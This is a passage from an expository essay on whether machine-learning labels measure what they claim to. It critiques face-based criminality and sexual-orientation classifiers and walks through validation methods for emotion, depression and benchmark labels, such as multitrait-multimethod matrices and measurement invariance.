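In *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) describe a starker case, a study by Mahdi Hashemi and Margeret Hall that reported 97% accuracy in distinguishing "criminal" from "non-criminal" faces. All the "criminal" faces were police mugshots from one American collection, and all the others came from five unrelated collections. The mugshots were digital copies of printed photographs, while the other pictures were taken directly of live people, and the original file formats also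 differed. Because a mugshot records an arrest rather than a conviction, some people labeled "criminal" may not have been convicted.

To show the effect of such differences, Bowyer and colleagues took 1,721 pictures from the mugshot collection and 1,721 from a collection of web photographs. They trained a simple classifier on 60% of them, and it identified the source of the rest with 95.86% accuracy. They then tried it on 689 faces from a third collection, in which they expected almost nobody to have a conviction, and it classified 63% of them as criminal.

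Using a single source removes this problem. Bowyer and colleagues cite a study that did this and found that people could identify the faces of convicted people slightly better than chance. Even that would not show that criminals are born with a certain kind of face, because judges and juries see the defendant. If they are harsher on people who look threatening, appearance will predict conviction even if it doesn't predict crime. The face would then influence the label, as it does when annotators label a scowl "anger".

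The best-known study on predicting sexual orientation from pictures is by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, who used 35,326 pictures from an American dating site and self-reported labels. Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, give the model's accuracy as 81% for men and 71% for women. The test used pairs of people, one gay and one heterosexual, so guessing would score 50%. In a population where few people are gay, many of the people the model labelled gay would be heterosexual.

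Wang and Kosinski argued that gay people's faces tend to be less typical of their gender, and that this supports a theory linking sexual orientation to hormones in the womb. But the pictures also contained other information. *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes* notes that the composite face of heterosexual women seems to have eyeshadow on. According to The Economist's *Advances in AI are used to spot signs of sexuality*, the areas that mattered most for women included the hair and neckline. Dating-site pictures may also be unusually revealing, because people choose them to attract a particular kind of partner.

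Kosinski and Wang reply in *Author Note* that two teams have replicated their result with independent data. One replication is John Leuner's *A Replication Study* (2019), in which his version of the neural network was right 68% of the time for men and 77% for women. A model given only heavily blurred faces reached 63% and 72%, so colour and brightness carried much of the information. But deliberate changes to make-up, glasses and facial hair did not alter the models' predictions. The replication confirms that dating pictures contain clues to orientation, but it does not establish how much comes from the shape of the face and how much from grooming and lifestyle.

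### Where depression begins

Few psychiatrists doubt that depression exists or that people's answers to questions are evidence of it, but they have more trouble deciding where it begins. The standard American manual requires at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest, for two weeks, along with distress or difficulty in daily life. Someone with four symptoms may be almost as unwell as someone with five.

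Dataset builders decide who counts as depressed in different ways. Some use a questionnaire with a cut-off score, some search social media for statements such as "I was diagnosed with depression", and some pay for clinical interviews. A woman who was diagnosed five years ago, mentions it online and has since mostly recovered might score 9 on a questionnaire with a cut-off of 10. Her questionnaire label would be "not depressed", the label from her posts would be "depressed", and an interviewer could reasonably choose either.

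DAIC-WOZ is a widely used collection of 189 interviews conducted by an animated interviewer that people controlled out of sight. Its labels come from an eight-question form, usually with a cut-off of 10 out of 24. In *DAIC-WOZ* (2024), Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues found that models given the interviewer's side of the conversation focused on the part about past mental-health problems. The researchers deliberately exploited this shortcut to reach an F1 score of 0.90, the highest at the time for a text-only model. The interviewer's follow-up questions had revealed the label, much as forum members revealed theirs by mentioning their type.

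Even without that clue, the labels would still depend on the choice of cut-off. Suppose clinical interviews would identify depression in 100 of 1,000 people, and a questionnaire flags 85 of those 100 and 135 of the other 900. A model that predicted the questionnaire label perfectly would be right about only 39% of the people it flagged. Such a model resembles the perfect scowl detector, but here researchers can measure the error by interviewing a sample of the same people. If they kept the total scores, they could also change the cut-off without collecting new data.

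### The charge of pseudoscience

Physiognomy is the practice of inferring character from the form of the body, especially the face. Andrews and colleagues argue that machine learning has revived it, and that researchers mistake accurate predictions for evidence of a theory. Besides Wang and Kosinski's study, they cite one in which researchers predicted personality questionnaire scores from photographs and took their success as a sign of a possible biological basis. They also warn that unstated theories escape scrutiny, and that acting on a wrong theory hurts people. Physiognomists' theories helped justify slavery and forced sterilisation.

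The charge of pseudoscience is strongest against treating a classifier's accuracy as support for a theory. Wu and Zhang reasoned that low accuracy would refute face-based inference, and then took high accuracy as support for it, although differences between the photographs could have produced that accuracy. Testing a discredited idea is not pseudoscience in itself, and they say they only wanted to find out whether a classifier could do the task. They also say they oppose any practical use. They calculate that if 0.36% of men are criminals, a man whom their model classifies as criminal has only a 4.39% chance of being one.

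In *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence*, Sublime (2024) traces the problem to confusing correlation with causation. Doctors know that diseases cause symptoms, but a diagnostic model infers disease from symptoms without representing that mechanism. This is a good reason not to infer causes from a model, but not a sufficient reason to reject its predictions, since a barometer can help forecast a storm without causing it. Predictions of criminality from faces fail for a more specific reason: the correlations may disappear when the photographs come from a different source.

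The charge of physiognomy applies only partly to emotion recognition. Andrews and colleagues quote Georg Christoph Lichtenberg's 1778 definition of physiognomy, which explicitly excludes "all temporary signs of emotions". Under this definition, inferring a hostile character from the shape of someone's brow is physiognomy, but inferring annoyance from a passing scowl is not.

### Do all data depend on theory?

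Philosophers have given considerable support to the claim that every label depends on some theory. A defender of emotion labels might therefore argue that labels that depend on a disputed theory pose no special problem.

In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) criticises the belief that machine learning can find patterns in raw data without theory. Learning from examples means generalising to new cases, and observations alone never justify that step, as David Hume argued in the eighteenth century. Even grouping several experiences as instances of one thing requires a concept of that thing. The related "no free lunch" theorems show that no learning method outperforms the others when every possible pattern in the world is equally likely, so a method works only if its assumptions suit the data.

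Andrews compares AlphaFold 2 with a popular way of analysing gene activity in single cells. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and it uses biological theory throughout. Its developers supplied information about evolutionary relationships and based its training penalties on the geometry of chemical bonds. In the single-cell method, researchers compress data with thousands of dimensions into a two-dimensional plot and look for groups. Its supporters present it as free of human preconceptions. When Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tried it on data with a known shape, the plot obscured that shape and showed groups that were not in the data.

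Other philosophers want to distinguish ways of depending on theory. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, describe Wolfgang Pietsch's view that theory is needed to frame the problem and choose relevant variables, but that the method itself need not assume how those variables are related. Their own account introduces three terms:

| Term | Meaning | An example with emotion labels |
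|---|---|---|
| Theory-indifference | A step in building a model requires no theory of its subject | The training program reduces its loss in the same way for faces and for share prices |
| Theory-aid | Users rely on theory to interpret the finished model | A psychologist checks whether the "anger" output responds to lowered brows |
| Theory-infection | Theory enters a model unnoticed, for instance through its data | The model sorts faces into six emotions because its labels do |

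Termine and colleagues disagree with Andrews less than it seems. They accept that AlphaFold's developers used theory, but say that in many fields, engineers can build accurate models with little knowledge of the subject. Both accounts imply that an engineer with no opinion about emotion can still produce a model that depends on basic-emotion theory. Termine and colleagues compare this to an infection without symptoms, since the theory plays no explicit part in training.

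Neither account supports the second half of the defender's reply. Even if all data depend on theory, some theories may be better supported than others, and researchers may find errors more easily in some than in others.

### Evidence from outside the label

It matters more whether independent evidence could show that a label is wrong. That evidence may also depend on theory, as long as it doesn't assume the theory in dispute. For example, biologists can check a predicted protein shape against an experiment that relies on the physics of X-rays. AlphaFold learned from structures obtained this way, so a flaw in the method could distort both its predictions and the experiments used to check them. But biologists also have other methods with different weaknesses.

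The table applies this test to the labels in this section and to anger.

| Label | Evidence that could show it wrong | What that evidence would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted criminal | DNA from the crime scene | Whether the act should be a crime |
| Sexual orientation | The person's own later account | Whether a face reveals it |
| Depressed, by questionnaire | A clinical interview | Where depression should begin |
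| Myers-Briggs type | A different result on the official test | Whether people come in types |
| Angry, by observers' judgement | A private self-report and knowledge of the situation | Whether anger is a single natural kind |

Bowyer and colleagues use a photograph of Thomas Doswell, who spent 19 years in an American prison for a crime he did not commit, as an illustration. DNA evidence could free him because it had nothing to do with his face. A second Myers-Briggs test is a less independent check, since it can show that someone was given the wrong type but assumes the types exist. A person's own report of anger can help correct a mistaken observer, but a constructionist and a basic-emotion theorist will still disagree about what the person is reporting.

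The test is a matter of degree, and passing it does not make a model valid. Even if every conviction in a dataset were accurate, the police could have taken all the photographs of criminals, and a model could learn to recognize police photographs instead of criminals. Labels that fail the test may still be correct.

### What emotion labels share with the others

The most widespread failure, in which models predict labels from incidental clues, has little to do with theory and could happen with a label nobody disputes. Models used image sources in the mugshot data and could use stated types in the personality data. Emotion datasets are vulnerable too. Cowen's network, for example, associated sunglasses with pride. Researchers can often fix this by matching the pictures or removing the clues. For criminality, Bowyer and colleagues suggest comparing identical twins when only one has a criminal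 record.

Because emotion theories concern temporary facial movements, researchers can film the same person when angry and when calm. This keeps the face constant, and also the camera and clothes if the researchers are careful. Researchers testing a theory about the permanent shape of a face do not have this easier option.

The evidence for a link to faces is also weaker for criminality than for emotion. Both sides of the emotion dispute accept some association between faces and feelings, but no comparable body of evidence links the shape of a face to crime. Bowyer and colleagues also contrast the two, and they regard emotion as a sound subject for facial analysis because, they say, known configurations of the face correspond to particular emotions. That is too generous, because people often feel an emotion without making the predicted face.

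Emotion labels have most in common with personality types. With both, annotators can replace a person's own account with their impression of that person, and scoring someone between two categories still means assuming the categories. People may also have learned to describe themselves in the scheme's terms, so even self-reports may partly depend on it. Like depression labels, emotion labels require an arbitrary cutoff, since an annotator must decide when irritation becomes anger. But a depression questionnaire produces a total that researchers can later divide at a different point, whereas most emotion datasets keep only the word.

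## How can researchers detect an invalid construct inherited from labels?

Researchers need evidence beyond the labels themselves to find out whether "anger" labels measure anger. Some of this evidence is in files they already have, but the rest requires new annotators or new information about the people in the data.

### Why the usual evidence is not enough

Dataset builders usually defend their labels by reporting how often annotators agreed. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They warn that annotators may agree because they share a flawed assumption or misread the instructions in the same way. They trace annotation problems to five sources: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. Hiring more annotators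 mainly helps with error.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) explains that agreement between very similar methods is evidence of reliability, while evidence of validity comes from agreement between methods that are as different as possible. Two annotators who look at the same photograph and choose from the same list are using almost the same method, so their agreement is mainly evidence of reliability. Accuracy on held-out test examples adds little evidence of validity, because the same annotators usually labelled those too.

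Some engineers also use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influence a model's output. If the map for "anger" highlights lowered brows, the model is probably using the brows, but the map would look the same whether the person was angry or concentrating. Saliency maps are better at exposing problems, such as a model that relies on sunglasses. Psychologists have long used similar evidence to evaluate tests. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) points out that if people often misread the questions in a mathematics test, a low score no longer clearly means poor mathematics. Watching how people reach their answers can discredit an interpretation of their scores, but a sensible-looking process does not prove that the interpretation is right.

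### How Cronbach and Meehl reasoned

A psychologist can often validate a test by comparing it with a criterion, an outcome that people already agree they want to know. For example, an employer who uses a puzzle to choose workers cares only whether it predicts good work. Anger has no such criterion, and Cronbach and Meehl wanted a method for cases like this.

Cronbach and Meehl proposed judging a measure by how well it fits a "nomological network", the set of laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to observable things. A simple network for anger might include the laws that people get angry when somebody obstructs them, that angry people are more likely to confront others, and that anger fades after an apology. These laws can be statistical. If a measure of anger rises and falls as they predict, that is evidence that it measures anger.

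Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that supposedly measures proneness to anxiety. Scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. But the test might measure academic ambition instead, since ambitious students would also dread failing. Further studies find that the scores correlate at 0.45 with other students' ratings of how tense the person is, at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. The near-zero correlations are as useful as the high ones because they count against the ambition explanation.

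A prediction may fail because the measure is bad, the theory is wrong, or the experiment did not test the prediction properly. Researchers who change the theory to fit the result need new data to test the changed version, because it may fit only the first sample.

Cronbach and Meehl also point out that somebody who rejects the theory behind a test cannot accept a validation that depends on that theory. For example, a study of emotion labels that assumes scowls accompany anger, and then finds that the "anger" labels fit scowls, gives a constructionist no reason to trust the labels. An audit of disputed labels therefore needs to test predictions that both sides accept, or cases where the two sides predict different results.

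The eight tests below run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

### Tests that use existing files

Researchers can start by reconstructing the rule behind the labels. They list everything the annotators or software used, such as facial action units, search terms or questionnaire answers, and train a simple program to predict the labels from that list. If a label is named after a feeling, but facial movements predict it almost perfectly and nobody asked the people on film how they felt, the label is probably another name for the movements. Varanka and colleagues used this test to show that action units predict some micro-expression labels almost perfectly but self-reports poorly.

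Facial movements could also predict honest self-reports with a high score if faces and feelings were closely linked, so researchers need to confirm from the documentation that the movements helped determine the label. They should also test the program on new examples, because a program with many codes and few examples can memorise the answers.

The same problem can arise outside emotion research. One data scientist interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues struggled to predict cardiovascular complications in people with diabetes, and switched to a kidney outcome more closely related to the available blood markers. Those markers were so close to the new outcome's definition that it was unclear whether the model had found a real signal.

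A second low-effort test compares labels with the same name in different datasets. Researchers train a model on each dataset, run all the models on the same examples, and adjust for how common the label was in each training set. If the models still rank the examples differently, the shared name is misleading, as Öhman and Koufakou found for surprise, though the cause may be different source material rather than different meanings. Agreement between the models is weak evidence of validity when the datasets took their categories from the same theory. Researchers can learn more from the test by labeling a small sample of the new material. In the same study, about 50 random annotations were nearly enough to correct the scale of scores for one dataset, but rare emotions needed more because small samples often contained no examples of them.

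Researchers can also remove the labels and let a program look for clusters. They first test what the program can detect by planting artificial categories in the data and making them weaker until the program misses them. Real recordings are better for this than random noise. If the program recovers weak planted categories but finds nothing that matches the labels, that counts against the labels as sharply separate categories, though not against the semantic-space view.

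The number of examples can also mislead. In their clustering study, Azari and colleagues defended their sample size by comparing 180 scans per person with a maximum of three clusters. But the relevant comparison is with the number of quantities the model has to estimate. A bell-shaped cloud that can stretch in any direction in $d$ dimensions needs

$$d + \frac{d(d+1)}{2}$$

of them to describe its centre and shape. In ten dimensions that is 65 per cloud, so three clouds need more quantities than there are scans. With so many, a criterion that penalises complexity will tend to favour fewer clusters, whether or not more exist. Planting categories in a dataset of the same size would show how serious this problem is.

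### Tests that need new annotators

Researchers can relabel a sample under a rival theory. For example, they might randomly select 1,000 pictures of call-centre staff and have new annotators label them in three ways: with the original list of labels, with appraisal questions such as whether something is blocking the person's goal, and in their own words. They would then train the same kind of model on each set of labels and check whether the models support the same conclusions. Comparing accuracy would be less useful, because each model has a different target.

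Suppose anger among the staff appeared to rise by five percentage points in March, based on the original labels. A model trained on new labels chosen from the original list shows a rise of four points, while one trained on free answers shows none. The conclusion then depends on the list. Relabelling with the original list is an essential control because it shows how much the result changes when only the annotators change.

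Öhman and Koufakou compared average emotion scores between pairs of text collections. In 8 of 15 cases, the direction of the difference depended on which dataset's labels the model had learned. Converting the scores to ranks removed five of these eight reversals.

This test can mislead because researchers have to translate between schemes. Appraisal questions have no answer called "anger", and somebody has to decide whether "fed up" in a free answer counts as angry. A researcher who makes these decisions after seeing the results could produce almost any conclusion. It is safer if people who have not seen the results make these decisions in advance.

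Researchers can also vary the context while keeping the face the same. They might show three groups of annotators the same two-second clip of the scowling woman, telling one group that somebody has just insulted her, telling another that she is doing a crossword, and giving the third no context. If the share who answer "anger" falls from 80% with the insult to 15% with the crossword, the label depends on the context as well as the face. A model that sees only the face will then learn the situations that annotators tend to imagine.

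Researchers should also keep the note the same and change the face, because annotators may answer from the note and hardly look at the clip. If the labels are meant to record feelings, a large effect of context doesn't count against them, since knowing about the insult might make the annotators' judgement more accurate.

Another version changes people's facial expressions while keeping their feelings the same, as far as possible. Cronbach and Meehl mention experiments in which people took a test after being told either to tell the truth or to make themselves look good to an employer. If the instructions change the scores a lot, the scores are weaker evidence of what the person is usually like. An engineer could ask call-centre staff to look friendly during half of their calls. If the model's "happiness" scores rise during those calls but the staff privately report the same mood, the scores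 mostly reflect the instruction. This comparison takes more work than changing a note because it needs self-reports and new recordings.

### Comparing independent sources

The most informative test compares measures that are likely to make different mistakes. For the same moment, researchers can collect the person's own report, observers' judgements of the face, a description of the situation and bodily signals such as heart rate. Bodily signals can help show whether the person was agitated, but they cannot identify anger. The separate sets of labels in 4DME already allow part of this comparison.

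Campbell and Fiske recommend measuring at least two constructs, each by at least two methods, and putting all the correlations in one table, called the multitrait-multimethod matrix ("trait" is their word for a construct). Every score mixes the construct with effects of the method, such as an annotator's habit of giving high ratings, and researchers can't separate the two with only one construct or one method.

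They look for four things in the matrix:

| What to check | For annotators' ratings of anger |
|---|---|
| Different methods agree about the same construct | They correlate clearly with self-reported anger |
| This agreement beats correlations that share neither construct nor method | They correlate more with self-reported anger than with self-reported fear |
| It also beats correlations between different constructs measured the same way | They correlate more with self-reported anger than with the annotators' ratings of fear |
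| The constructs are related in the same way whatever the method | If anger is closer to disgust than to joy in ratings, it is in self-reports too |

The first check tests convergent validity, and the others test discriminant validity, the degree to which a measure differs from measures of other things.

Campbell and Fiske found that published measures often failed these checks. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78, but the ratings of each trait correlated with a word-association test of the same trait at only 0.10 to 0.16. The classmates may mainly have been rating how much they liked each child.

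Some measures did better. In an assessment of 124 clinical psychologists, ratings of assertiveness by staff, teammates and the psychologists themselves showed correlations of 0.46 to 0.71 with one another. Campbell and Fiske considered this study's results typical of the best validity that personality ratings could offer at the time.

### A worked example

In an invented example, researchers film 400 people. Annotators rate each clip for anger and for fear on separate scales, and the people on film privately report how much of each they felt. The annotators' anger ratings correlate at 0.25 with self-reported anger, but at 0.55 with the same annotators' fear ratings. The scales are separate because if annotators had to choose one emotion per clip, choosing anger would rule out fear and tend to make the correlation between the two ratings negative.

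With 400 people, a correlation of 0.25 is about five standard errors above zero, so the anger ratings contain some information about reported anger. But they fail the third check, because they correlate more strongly with the annotators' fear ratings than with reported anger. The annotators may partly be rating how upset people look, or people may often have felt angry and afraid at the same time. The other correlations in the matrix can help to distinguish these explanations.

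| | Annotators: anger | Annotators: fear | Self-report: anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators: fear | 0.55 | | |
| Self-report: anger | 0.25 | 0.21 | |
| Self-report: fear | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The people on film seldom report anger and fear together (0.10), so mixed feelings are an unlikely explanation for the 0.55 correlation. The annotators' anger ratings also track reported fear (0.23) almost as well as reported anger (0.25), and 400 people are too few to tell these correlations apart. "Looks upset" would be a better name for these ratings than "anger". If their correlation with reported fear had been 0.02, the ratings would have contained information specific to anger, mixed with a general impression.

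The 0.25 alone does not show that the annotators are to blame, since people may misremember or hide their anger, and both measures contain random error. If the reliability of the self-reports is 0.5 and that of the ratings is 0.8, the correlation without that error would be

$$\frac{0.25}{\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.8}} \approx 0.40$$

The same correction raises the correlation between the two sets of ratings from 0.55 to about 0.69 if both sets have a reliability of 0.8, so the ratings still fail the third check. A sample in which almost nobody was angry would also lower the correlations. Despite these results, anger could still be a real category, and faces could still carry information about it. Other annotators who could hear the people and knew the situation might do better.

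Cronbach and Meehl suggest estimating limits on how much of a test's variation reflects the construct, instead of declaring the test valid or invalid. The anger ratings share about 6% of their variation with the self-reports, which gives a tentative lower limit. They share about 30% with the fear ratings (the square of 0.55). If anger were by definition unrelated to fear, that 30% would be irrelevant to anger, and the upper limit would be 70%. Few theorists would accept that definition, because anger and fear are both unpleasant, agitated states, so even the upper limit depends on the theory.

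### Checking groups and outcomes

Measurement invariance means that a score has the same meaning in different groups. In one common model, the score that a person in group $g$ gets on indicator $i$ is

$$x_i = \tau_{ig} + \lambda_{ig}\,\eta + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\eta$ is the person's level of anger, $\lambda_{ig}$ is how strongly the indicator responds to it, $\tau_{ig}$ is the expected score when anger is zero, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random error. If $\lambda$ is the same in both groups, a given increase in anger raises the score by the same amount in each. To compare the groups' averages, researchers also need $\tau$ to be the same.

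Suppose a model's expected anger score for a person with anger level $\eta$ is $1 + 2\eta$ in one group and $1.8 + 2\eta$ in another, perhaps because people in the second group have naturally lower brows. The model can rank people equally well within each group. But if one person from each group has an anger level of 1, their expected scores are 3 and 3.8, so an employer who investigates everybody scoring above 3.5 will tend to pick out only the second person.

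To test for this, researchers fit the model to several indicators at once, such as the program's score, annotators' ratings and self-reports, and check whether forcing $\lambda$ and $\tau$ to be equal across groups makes the fit clearly worse. If it does, the scores do not mean the same thing in both groups. But if all the indicators share a bias, the test can miss it, and researchers may mistake the bias for a real difference in anger. Equal average scores do not establish invariance either, because a real difference between the groups could cancel out a bias. Öhman and Koufakou describe a formal analysis of this kind as a natural next step for text emotion labels, but they have not yet done one.

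In the most expensive test on the list, researchers follow people over time to see whether the scores predict something that one theory forecasts and its rivals do not. For example, a basic-emotion theorist might forecast that a facial anger score will predict confrontation even after allowing for how displeased and agitated the person looks. A theorist who thinks faces show only displeasure and agitation would expect the anger score to add nothing to the prediction. Researchers can write down both forecasts before collecting the data, then compare predictions made with and without the anger score.

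*AI Assisted Economics Measurement From Survey* (2026) treats a high correlation between supposedly distinct survey constructs as a sign of contamination, then tests whether each one adds information that the others lack. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), which discusses labels in education, recommends checking that specific labels predict distinct outcomes. If "anger" and "fear" scores predict exactly the same behaviour, separate names are hard to justify.

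An anger score can predict arguments without measuring anger. A scowling employee may have more arguments because customers react badly to scowls, even if she is calm. Success with one label is also weak evidence for the others. Cronbach and Meehl describe a study of a career questionnaire in which most students who scored high on interest in engineering were working in engineering 19 years later. They thought this gave only slight support to the questionnaire's other scores, because interests in art or management might settle later in life. Similarly, successful predictions from the anger score would leave the "disgust" labels largely untested.

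### If every measure is fallible

A sceptic can object that none of these tests measures anger directly. Self-reports, observers' judgments, situations and bodily signals are all fallible, so comparing them might show only that several bad measures disagree, or that they share the same error.

Cronbach and Meehl reply with the history of the thermometer. People first judged temperature by touch, which is unreliable, and accepted mercury columns because they roughly agreed with it. The columns then proved better than touch. Different observers agreed on the readings, samples of the same substance melted at nearly the same reading, and the pressure of a gas rose almost linearly with the reading. Later, a theory of moving particles explained why mercury expands when heated.

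Imperfect measures can help in this way if their errors are independent. Suppose three measures share one common cause and have unrelated errors. The share of variation in the first measure that comes from the common cause is then

$$\lambda_1^2 = \frac{r_{12}\,r_{13}}{r_{23}}$$

where $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the first and second measures, and so on. If observers' ratings correlate at 0.25 with self-reports and at 0.30 with how infuriating other people consider the situation, and the last two measures correlate at 0.40, the observers' share is $0.25 \times 0.30 / 0.40$, or about 19%. No measure in the calculation has to be perfect.

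The errors may not be independent, though. Some participants in the virtual-reality study judged how they felt partly by reasoning about what the video ought to make them feel, which would make self-reports agree too closely with ratings of the situation. If only 0.20 of the 0.40 came from the common cause, the observers' share would be about 38% instead of 19%. The common cause could also be unpleasantness or how dramatic the event was, so researchers need to measure other emotions too, as Campbell and Fiske advise.

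Researchers can therefore learn from fallible measures by looking for convergence, but success is not guaranteed. Physicists found regular laws that made the thermometer trustworthy. Emotion researchers have so far found weaker and more variable relationships, and constructionists would expect no single cause behind all the measures of anger. If measures with different weaknesses kept failing to converge under good conditions, that would support the constructionists, although poor measurement could also explain the failure.

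### What practitioners do

Guerdan and colleagues' interviews with data scientists give some idea of how people choose and check labels at work. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, and none of the interviews was about emotion data, so the results may not apply to people who build emotion datasets.

The data scientists weighed a target's validity against how well a model could predict it, how simple it was, how easily it would transfer to other places, and what it would cost. They were often flexible about validity but strict about prediction. One required a score of at least 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Guerdan and colleagues suggest this is because predictive performance is easy to reduce to one number, while validity needs several kinds of evidence. An engineer with the same habit might prefer labels taken from facial movements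 to self-reports because the movements are easier to predict.

Many of the researchers checked validity, though seldom in formal terms. One pointed out that staffing and crowding can keep people in an emergency department for 12 hours, so a long stay may not mean severe illness. Another printed out student essays and asked former teachers why each had received its score. A third worked with vets on 20 to 30 versions of a rule for identifying animal diseases, and accepted that about 10% of the labels would be wrong.

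In another project, a data scientist built a model that predicted the results of coeliac disease tests well. But doctors had ordered the tests for people who already seemed ill, and the clinic wanted to use the model on all its patients. No accuracy score would have prompted the team to check for this mismatch, and they abandoned the project when they found no way around it. Datasets of faces from the web can have a similar flaw if people are more likely to caption a picture "angry" when the face looks stereotypically angry.

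Researchers do not always validate the labels they use to check a model. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) reviews how social scientists check measurements made by large language models. The most common check was to compare the model's output with labels the researchers treated as a gold standard. In seven papers, those labels came from ready-made software such as LIWC, a word-counting program, and five of the seven did not validate the software for their task. Agreement with labels of unknown quality is weak evidence that a measurement is valid. Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* complains that few researchers in psychology follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

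### Statistical proposals from 2026

Several recent proposals apply Campbell and Fiske's approach to AI, usually by comparing many imperfect measures at once. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped benchmarks meant to measure similar things and calculated how closely the benchmarks' rankings of the models agreed. Hardly any benchmarks have been tested for construct validity, so they compared each one with a whole group rather than treating any single benchmark as the standard.

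For safety concepts, benchmarks in the same group often agreed only weakly. For capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning, rankings often agreed as well between groups as within them, which suggests that the benchmarks do not separate these capabilities well. In some cases, a shared answer format affected agreement more than a shared concept did. BBQ-accuracy is supposed to measure social bias, but its rankings resembled those of reasoning benchmarks more than those of other bias benchmarks.

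Desai and colleagues also tested whether two benchmarks needed separate explanations. They predicted models' right and wrong answers to individual questions twice, first assuming that one underlying ability explained both benchmarks and then giving each benchmark its own. The difference in predictive accuracy was

$$\Delta\text{AUC} = \text{AUC}_{\text{separate}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{shared}}$$

AUC is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher predicted score than an incorrect one. A difference in AUC near zero suggests that one ability is enough, while a clearly positive difference suggests that the benchmarks measure different things. Researchers could apply the same test to "anger" labels from two datasets. A difference would justify a closer look but would not prove that either set was invalid, as Desai and colleagues caution about their own results.

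*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) shows that correlated scores can have a mundane common cause. Social scientists often use factor models, which explain many correlated scores by a few hidden abilities. When these are applied to language models, the main "ability" tends to be a stand-in for the model's size. Kearns's alternative treats size as a separate influence on the abilities and allows for measurement error in the scores. It fitted a large set of benchmark results better than the usual factor model. Its estimates also predicted results on other benchmarks more accurately than a rival method that condenses scores into a few abilities without allowing for measurement error. In emotion data, picture quality or the amount of visible movement might similarly make several measures rise and fall together without any of them measuring anger.

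*EviDial* (2026) applies the matrix to data about depression, with nine symptoms as the constructs and five protocols as the methods. The average correlation was 0.738 for the same symptom under different protocols and 0.309 for different symptoms under the same protocol. This is the pattern Campbell and Fiske hoped for, but the correlations differed by language, at 0.84 and 0.51 in the Chinese data and 0.55 and 0.05 in the English data. *EviDial* notes that these correlations do not independently confirm construct validity. Their strength as evidence of validity depends on how different the five protocols are, because agreement between similar protocols would mostly be evidence of reliability.

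Psychologists have not settled on one way to analyse such matrices. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the usual statistical models often fail to reach a solution, do not always separate constructs clearly from methods, and come in several competing versions. It proposes an extended version of Campbell and Fiske's original guidelines. An auditor would do well to publish the whole matrix so that others can analyse it differently.

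### What the documentation should state

Researchers cannot run many of these tests without knowing how a dataset got its labels. Researchers have proposed several formats for documenting datasets, but Harvey and colleagues note that many papers do not describe their annotation process. Cronbach and Meehl thought the manual for a psychological test should state the interpretation its author proposes, how well supported the author thinks it is, and the evidence and reasoning behind that belief. They also thought the manual should outline the theory behind the test and mark any speculative parts.

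The table adapts this advice to a dataset of faces, with invented entries.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| What the label stands for | Anger that viewers see in a still face, not anger the person felt |
| Where the categories came from | Ekman's six emotions, copied from an earlier dataset |
| Which parts of the theory scientists dispute | Whether anger has a characteristic facial expression |
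| How the pictures were found | Web searches for emotion words, so faces without an emotional caption are rare |
| What annotators saw and could answer | A face without its caption; six emotions, "neutral" and "none of these" |
| How their answers became one label | The most common of five answers, with a random choice in a tie; the file includes all five |
| What evidence supports the label | A new group of viewers chose the same word for 70% of a sample |
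| Which tests it failed | Ratings of anger and fear were hard to tell apart |
| Which tests nobody has run | Comparison with self-reports; measurement invariance |
| Which conclusions it cannot support | That a particular person is angry |

Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to report negative evidence about a published test as a "stop sign" that would discourage people from using the test until somebody had reconciled it with its construct. Dataset maintainers could do this by listing failed validity tests in the documentation. They could also release a version with more accurate label names, such as "looks angry" for a label based on viewers' judgements and "lowered brows" for one based on movement.
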